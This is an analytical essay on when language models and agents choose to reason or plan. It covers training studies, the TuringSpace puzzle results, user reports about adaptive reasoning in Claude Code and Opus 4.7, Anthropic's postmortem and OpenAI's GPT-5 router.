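When the large model planned at every step, it used over three times as many tokens as when it planned every four steps, and scored hardly better than when it never planned. In a second environment, where agents search for a target in a network they can only partly see, agents that planned at every step backtracked most often. But the best interval depends on the model and the task. In that network, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it planned at most about once, at the start.

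When asked to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. So Paglieri and colleagues had the large model play 1,024 games, making a new plan every 2 to 12 steps, and trained the small model to imitate it. They picked the interval for each game at random, so the examples showed how to plan but contained little information about when. The small model had to learn when to plan in the second stage, from the rewards in the game. It eventually scored slightly higher than the large model's best, using 85 per cent fewer tokens.

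The first stage was essential. Without it, the small model over-planned, using over 10,000 tokens and scoring worse than if it had never planned.

At first, Paglieri and colleagues deducted reward for invalid actions, long responses and frequent planning, and agents often stopped planning entirely. They then removed these penalties. In a later experiment, they penalized only the number of tokens in each plan. The agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed.

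Paglieri and colleagues suggest that these agents had absorbed the strategy through practice and no longer needed to write it out. If so, the agents were right to plan less, as long as the game stayed the same. The researchers tested the trained agents only in Crafter, where every game has a new map but the same rules and achievements as the training games. It is therefore unknown whether the agents would start planning again if the rules changed.

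The agents were limited by the quality of their plans as well as by when they made them. When a person wrote the plans, the best agent completed the game by collecting a diamond after about 20 attempts, which it never did with its own plans. An agent whose plans are poor might therefore gain little from planning more often, even after a change in the environment.

### Choosing how deeply to think at each step

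*Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent four options at each step instead of two. The agent can act immediately, check its situation and the available actions first, review its goal and past attempts as well, or compare several actions by imagining what each would lead to. Only the last is clearly planning in the sense used here.

Yang and colleagues trained the agent in two text environments, one with household tasks and one with simple science experiments. A reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps needed thought, so they regenerated the reasoning for every step of each successful task at all four depths. They gave the most credit to the depth that made the model most confident in the action it took.

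With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on an average of 82.3 per cent of test tasks across the two environments and used 1,641 tokens per task. Ordinary GRPO, which started from a model trained on the same examples, reached 68.3 per cent with 4,367 tokens. In the household tasks, the agent trained with GRPO used the deepest level of thinking at 76.8 per cent of steps, compared with 12.3 per cent for the new method. With no length penalty, the GRPO agent had drifted towards thinking as deeply as possible at every step. Reinforcement learning can lead to either error, depending on what is rewarded.

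The trained agent also seems to adapt its depth of thinking to the stage of a task. In the science environment, it used the deepest level for 21.9 per cent of steps at the start of a task and 6.8 per cent later. Yang and colleagues also report that it thought more deeply in long tasks than in short ones. This result is less certain, because their percentages for short tasks are identical to those for all science tasks together, so one set is probably mislabelled.

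Confidence is a reasonable guide in training, where Yang and colleagues use it only for tasks that ended in success. But an agent that learns to act immediately when it is confident in an action may keep doing so after the environment changes, just as the driver is still certain about turning left at the church on the evening the bridge closes. The main experiments don't test this, since the test tasks came from the same two environments as the training tasks.

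### Too much thought for easy questions, too little for hard ones

Models without this kind of training often allocate their reasoning badly. He, Zhou and colleagues review earlier findings that reasoning models write far more than they need to on simple questions and give up promising approaches too soon on harder ones. In their own experiments, though, harder questions didn't always need more reasoning.

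They had Qwen models answer each mathematics question 64 times and sorted the questions by how often the model was right. On questions that a model got right between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, answers close to the average length of a correct answer were more accurate than much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on easier or harder questions. A model that gives up early on a question it can't solve is therefore not under-planning, because further reasoning would make its answer longer without making it more accurate.

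These comparisons don't prove that length caused the difference in accuracy. An answer may be very long because the model had already made a mistake and was trying to recover. Training experiments give more direct evidence. When He, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model with the reward for short answers, its reasoning became shorter at every level of difficulty, yet its accuracy rose on many questions that it had previously answered correctly only 25 to 50 per cent of the time. A somewhat larger model's reasoning first became shorter and later grew longer again, mainly because its wrong answers grew longer. So a length penalty doesn't always have the simple effect it had in the invented example.

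Their own method, CARE, tests for each question whether more reasoning currently helps. It sorts 16 attempts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It rewards length if the longer attempts are more accurate and penalises it if the shorter ones are. Training with CARE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics tests from 52.7 to 57.4 per cent and cut the tokens it used per answer from 11,078 to 6,907.

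Much of this improvement did not come from the length reward. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 54.8 per cent with 7,767 tokens, achieving about four fifths of the reduction in length. One reason may be that training limited answers to 6,144 tokens, which itself discourages long reasoning.

Xu and colleagues' models do decide whether to reason at all. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. MATH-500 is a set of school mathematics competition problems, and AIME is a much harder mathematics exam for American students.

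| Test | Accuracy if it never reasons | Accuracy if it always reasons | Accuracy if it chooses | Share answered without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.1% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 77.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 25.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.2% | 59.3% | 64.6% | 9.6% |

The model reasoned much more often where reasoning helped most, and it used 44 per cent fewer tokens on average than if it had always reasoned. But the last column overstates how often it answered from memory. The version that never reasons still writes 1,890 tokens per MATH-500 problem and over 10,000 per AIME problem, so a direct answer can apparently contain a lot of working outside the part set aside for reasoning.

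### A change of subject

The tests so far have used the same kind of problem as the training, but at different levels of difficulty. He, Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on competition mathematics, and some of the test problems were much harder. Xu and colleagues also trained only on mathematics, but they ran one test in another field, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

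The model answered only 31.3 per cent of these questions directly, fewer than we might expect if training had taught it that reasoning is seldom worthwhile. Its accuracy was 50.4 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for a version that always reasons and 35.3 per cent for one that never does.

The adaptive model reasoned more often on GPQA, the unfamiliar subject, than on MATH-500, although reasoning helped less there on average. It reasoned on 69 per cent of GPQA questions, where always reasoning adds about 12 percentage points over never reasoning. It reasoned on only 22 to 30 per cent of MATH-500 problems, where always reasoning adds 15 or 20 points, depending on the size of the model. If reasoning so often on GPQA is an error at all, it looks more like over-planning.

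But these averages don't show which questions the model answered without reasoning. It may have reasoned about questions it couldn't answer anyway and answered others too hastily. Comparing its accuracy with that of the version that always reasons doesn't rule this out, because that version doesn't seem to have had the same reinforcement learning. If this training also improved the reasoning itself, the improvement could hide a loss from skipping it. Making the model reason about the questions it answered directly would show whether it skipped reasoning too often.

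GPQA is more like the driver's new job as a courier than the closed bridge. Its questions look different from anything in the training set, so the model has evidence that its usual rule may not apply, and it has no practised answer to give.

### Where stronger models spend their reasoning

Paglieri, Xu and their colleagues trained small models. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how current models, which are much larger, allocate their reasoning on tasks designed to be difficult for machines. They built 125 kinds of visual puzzle that a player solves by clicking and dragging on a screen, for example by moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor. A program generates each puzzle anew, so models can't have memorised the solutions. People solved 94.1 per cent of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1 per cent.

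Ding and colleagues compared the reasoning of ten models, set to medium reasoning effort, on the hardest and easiest quarters of tasks.

| Model | Reasoning on the hardest tasks, relative to the easiest | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3 times | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0 times | 44.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.9 times | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.8 times | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At most 1.07 times | 37.1% |
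| Qwen3.8-Max | At most 1.07 times | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | At most 1.07 times | 30.1% |

Across all ten models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of tasks solved. The total amount of reasoning, on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of −0.75 with success. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved 32 per cent of the tasks.

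This counts against the idea that language models in general misjudge where reasoning is worthwhile. The strongest models reasoned about twice as much on the hardest puzzles, even though the puzzles were new. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.95. Ding and colleagues also counted tokens per attempt rather than per click. If hard puzzles take more clicks, a model that reasons equally long before every click will use more tokens on those puzzles without judging them to be harder.

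They also varied the effort setting for four models, which comes close to making a model plan. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 29.6 per cent at the lowest setting to 74.4 per cent at the highest, about the same as GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, so it could solve many puzzles that it failed when it reasoned less. Reasoning less wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a lower setting is in effect a request to do so. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6 and 33.6 per cent at every setting, so too little reasoning was not its main problem.

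### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. The solution takes seven crossings, and the puzzle will have appeared many times in a language model's training data. If the farmer has only a goat, he needs a single crossing, but a model that relies on the familiar wording may still answer seven.

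For a language model, such a puzzle is the closest equivalent to the closed bridge. It looks like one for which an immediate answer has always been right, so a model deciding when to reason has no obvious cue that it should. *Recitation over Reasoning* and *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, both from 2025, use familiar puzzles altered in this way. The models they tested are now well behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

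A model can get an altered puzzle wrong in two ways, which a score that counts only wrong answers does not distinguish. It may answer "seven" immediately, without checking whether the usual conditions apply. This is a failure of metacontrol if reasoning would have produced the right answer and been worth the effort. Or the model may reason for several pages and still answer "seven", perhaps because it assumes that the wolf and the cabbage must be there somewhere. In that case it did decide to reason, and the fault is in the reasoning, much as MuZero's was in its model or its stored values.

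Ding and colleagues show how common the second kind can be. They collected all 293 failed attempts by three models in one round of the puzzles and looked for the mistaken belief that decided each one. In 68 per cent of attempts, it appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4 per cent of attempts but had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5 per cent. In 58 attempts they worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of these they went back to the mistaken belief.

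In 66 per cent of the failures, the model made an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. In 74 per cent, it described a detail that wasn't there. Both errors were more common when the model reasoned longer. Invented details rose from 58 per cent in the quarter of attempts with the least reasoning to 85 per cent in the quarter with the most, and unsupported assumptions rose from 41 to 85 per cent. These models were acting on something like outdated knowledge while reasoning at great length, and a rule that made them reason more would not have helped.

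The analysis covers only failures, so it leaves out any attempt in which a model corrected itself in time and solved the puzzle, and it can't show how often reasoning corrects a wrong belief overall. Ding and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classify the attempts, though one of the researchers checked 50 and agreed with 92 per cent of the labels. The puzzles were new, not altered versions of familiar ones, so the assumptions need not have been correct answers to earlier puzzles.

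Xu and colleagues' adaptive model would be well suited to testing whether a model under-plans when a problem looks familiar, because its marker records every decision to reason or not. An experimenter could take mathematics problems that the model reliably answers without reasoning and change one condition in each, so that the old answer is wrong and the new one takes some work. For comparison, the model would also get equally hard problems with unfamiliar wording. Familiarity would be causing under-planning if the model skipped reasoning much more often on the altered problems than on the unfamiliar ones, and answered the altered ones correctly once the experimenter inserted the marker for reasoning.

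## Reports from deployed language models

Companies have released models that decide when to reason, and users complain when the models seem to decide badly. These complaints come from real work, where a wrong answer can waste a day, but nobody collected them to test a theory.

### Adaptive reasoning in Claude Code

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's Claude models read, write and run software for a user. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and made adaptive reasoning the default on 9 February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on the forum Hacker News that the model now decided how long to reason, which he thought generally worked better than the fixed reasoning budgets of earlier models. Users could switch back to a fixed budget and could also set an effort level, which makes the model more or less willing to reason.

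Weeks of complaints followed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), a senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some users suspected that Anthropic was holding the model back to save computing power, but the company denied making changes to free it up for other projects.

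One user had Claude analyse 6,852 log files of its own work from 30 January to 1 April (benvanik, 2026, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo. In March, Claude Code stopped showing users the model's reasoning, but each block of reasoning still came with a signature. Where both were available, the lengths of the reasoning and its signature had a correlation of 0.97, so the analysis could use signature length to estimate how much the model was reasoning.

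The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters per block before 9 February to about 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. Anthropic then lowered the default effort level, but the estimate was still about 600 from 12 March on. In these logs, the drop came after adaptive reasoning arrived and before the change in effort. But Opus 4.6 arrived at about the same time as adaptive reasoning, so the drop may instead reflect a new model that writes shorter reasoning. The estimate also misses the turns that matter most here, those in which the model doesn't reason. As Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, these turns contain no block to measure.

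The model also read fewer files before editing, with 6.6 per edit up to 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6 to 34 per cent. However, the early figures come from about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period, and the weekly number of files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 before adaptive reasoning was introduced. The work changed too. benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more, spread over ten projects, in early March.

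### Five transcripts

Another user, who had always set the effort level to high, sent Cherny the IDs of several conversations that had gone wrong. Cherny reported in early April that he had read five of them and that the model had made up details in certain turns, including a version number for the payment service Stripe, a list of software packages and the end of a git hash, the code that identifies a saved version of a program. The model had not reasoned at all in those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought the data pointed to adaptive reasoning "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns". He wrote that his team was investigating and suggested using a fixed reasoning budget in the meantime.

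This looks like under-planning. According to AWS, the Amazon cloud service that also offers Claude, the model "will almost always think" at high effort, so these turns were exceptions. Thinking might also have helped by leading the model to look up the missing hash, which it couldn't work out by reasoning alone.

But Cherny didn't report how many turns without reasoning were correct. Suppose there were 300 such turns and the model made something up in three of them. Even if reasoning had prevented all three errors, using it on all 300 turns would be worthwhile only if an error wastes more than 100 times as much time as reasoning on one turn takes. That may well be true in programming, where a made-up version number can take hours to track down, but we can't tell from the failures alone whether reasoning on every turn is worthwhile. The user had also chosen these conversations because they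 went wrong. Nothing suggests that the requests were unfamiliar to the model. Programmers routinely look up version numbers and hashes, and the model may have skipped reasoning because the requests looked easy.

The user who had sent the transcripts switched to a fixed budget but soon reported similar errors, and concluded that adaptive reasoning wasn't the problem. Another user found that the switch made a huge difference. Neither described running the same requests under both settings, which we would need to compare them.

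### Anthropic's postmortem

On 23 April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in its products.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | How it affected the model |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort of medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | It reasoned less unless users chose a higher level |
| A bug in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | It lost its earlier reasoning at every turn |
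| An instruction to keep messages very short | 16 to 20 April | It scored 3 per cent lower on one evaluation |

None of these is an error in a learned metacontrol policy. People at Anthropic chose the lower default, which made the model reason less, after internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users turned out to prefer better results even with longer waits, so it was the company that had misjudged the value of reasoning. Because of the bug, the model kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its approach.

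Anthropic doesn't mention adaptive reasoning in the postmortem, so it neither confirms nor rejects Cherny's diagnosis. The three changes also don't explain all the reported problems. The lower default didn't affect the user who sent the transcripts, because that user had chosen high effort. The first made-up hash this user remembered dates from 20 March, before the bug and the instruction to be brief. InfoQ finds that the symptoms in the log analysis closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the estimated length of the reasoning had already fallen by two thirds before any of them took effect.

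Anthropic was looking for the cause of a decline, and that kind of search finds recent changes. If adaptive reasoning had misjudged certain turns since 9 February, comparing one week in March with the next would not have revealed it.

### Later models

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what Cherny's colleagues found. It had released Opus 4.7 a week before the postmortem. That model no longer supports fixed budgets, so its users couldn't apply Cherny's workaround. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the model as "less prone to overthinking" and recommends asking it in words to think carefully when a problem is harder than it looks.

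Users of the Claude chat application soon complained that the model reasoned too little, and the newsletter writer thezvi collected their reactions in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote that the model regularly treated tasks outside mathematics and programming as "low effort" and so gave worse answers. Sean Strong, a product manager at Anthropic, replied that the model was "being trained to decide when to think" and that Anthropic hadn't yet tuned this perfectly in the chat application.

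Mollick's complaint is what we would expect if a model had learned when to reason by training on mathematics and code, then applied the same rule to essays and research. But Anthropic hasn't said which tasks it used for this training. Another user suspected that the company had simply set the application's effort level too low at launch and later raised it.

The journalist Kelsey Piper came closest to making the model reason. She gave it 1,000 words of her unpublished fiction and asked who had written them. With maximum reasoning, through the interface for programmers, it named her in all five attempts. In the chat application it was unreliable, and sometimes got the answer right only after she prodded it to think more. So in those cases the model could solve the problem but hadn't reasoned enough at first. However, she tested only one text, and her prodding may also have suggested to the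 model that its previous answer was wrong.

For the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic warned of "some risk of under-thinking" on moderately complex tasks at low effort and advised users to raise the level. It also let users of the chat application set the effort level. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users of that model can't turn adaptive reasoning off, and its default effort is medium. Anthropic had abandoned that level for Claude Code in April, though the same level may not mean the same amount of reasoning in a different model.

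### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI had faced similar complaints in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model. A separate program, called a router, chose between them for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether it needed tools and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct.

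The router could learn from these signals to use too little reasoning even if users' requests never changed. Someone who gets a wrong but plausible answer from the fast model may not notice, and then has no reason to switch models. People may also prefer a quick answer to a slightly better one. But continuous training should help a router adapt when requests do change, whereas a model with fixed weights would keep applying its old rule.

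The failure at launch was partly an engineering fault. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the switching system had broken for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outage isn't evidence of what the router had learned. But Altman also announced changes to "how the decision boundary works" so that users would get the right model more often, which suggests that the router sometimes chose badly even when it was working. OpenAI didn't report how often this happened, in which direction the router erred, or whether the boundary was learned in training or set by engineers.

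Users complained about too little reasoning, even though the use of reasoning had increased. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, it rose from under 1 to 7 per cent among free users and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic model switching for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, and made the fast model their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money, while The Decoder reports that automatic switching had also reduced ChatGPT's daily users.

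The net value of reasoning depends on whose interests we count. A user considers the wait and the quality of the answer, but a company also pays for the computation and may lose customers who don't like waiting. If a company trains a model to account for the company's own costs, the model may skip reasoning that a user would gladly have waited for. The user would call this under-planning, even though the model correctly estimated the net value of reasoning to the company.

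### What a developer would have to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI could test whether their models undervalue reasoning on unfamiliar requests, because they can run the same turn again under different settings. They would need to publish the following for a random sample of turns, including those that went well:

- the model version, effort level and instructions in force, and whether any earlier reasoning was missing;
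- the number of reasoning tokens, including zero;
- an independent check of the result, such as whether a hash really exists;
- the results of several repeats from the same saved state, some with forced reasoning and some without;
- a measure of how rare similar requests were in the training that taught the model when to reason.

Developers could protect their users' privacy by publishing these figures without the conversations.

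Suppose the sample contains 1,000 unfamiliar turns on which the model skipped reasoning. It gets 96 per cent right without reasoning and 99 per cent with it, so reasoning prevents 30 errors. If each error takes 15 minutes to fix, that saves 450 minutes. If reasoning takes 20 seconds per turn, it uses about 333 minutes, for a net saving of about 117 minutes. The model should therefore have reasoned on these turns, at least if it couldn't predict which ones it would get wrong without reasoning.

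Suppose that on 1,000 familiar turns without reasoning, forced reasoning prevents only 10 errors. It saves 150 minutes but again takes 333, so the model was right to skip it. Together, the two results would support the claim that the model misjudges the value of reasoning when requests are unfamiliar. If it also skipped reasoning too often on familiar turns, it would be undervaluing reasoning in general, and we wouldn't need a shift to explain its errors. If forced reasoning prevented no errors, they would have another cause, such as missing information.

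The developer should also rerun turns in which the model reasoned, this time without reasoning. Otherwise the test could detect only under-planning, not excessive reasoning on unfamiliar requests.

Customers can do part of this themselves. Anthropic now reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response, which benvanik had asked for. If customers tell the model when to think, Anthropic advises them to run a sample of their requests with and without this guidance and compare quality, waiting time and tokens. The model always reasons at the highest effort level, so customers could use that level to rerun requests that the model had answered without reasoning. But customers don't know what the model was trained on, so they can't tell which of their requests are unlike its training data.
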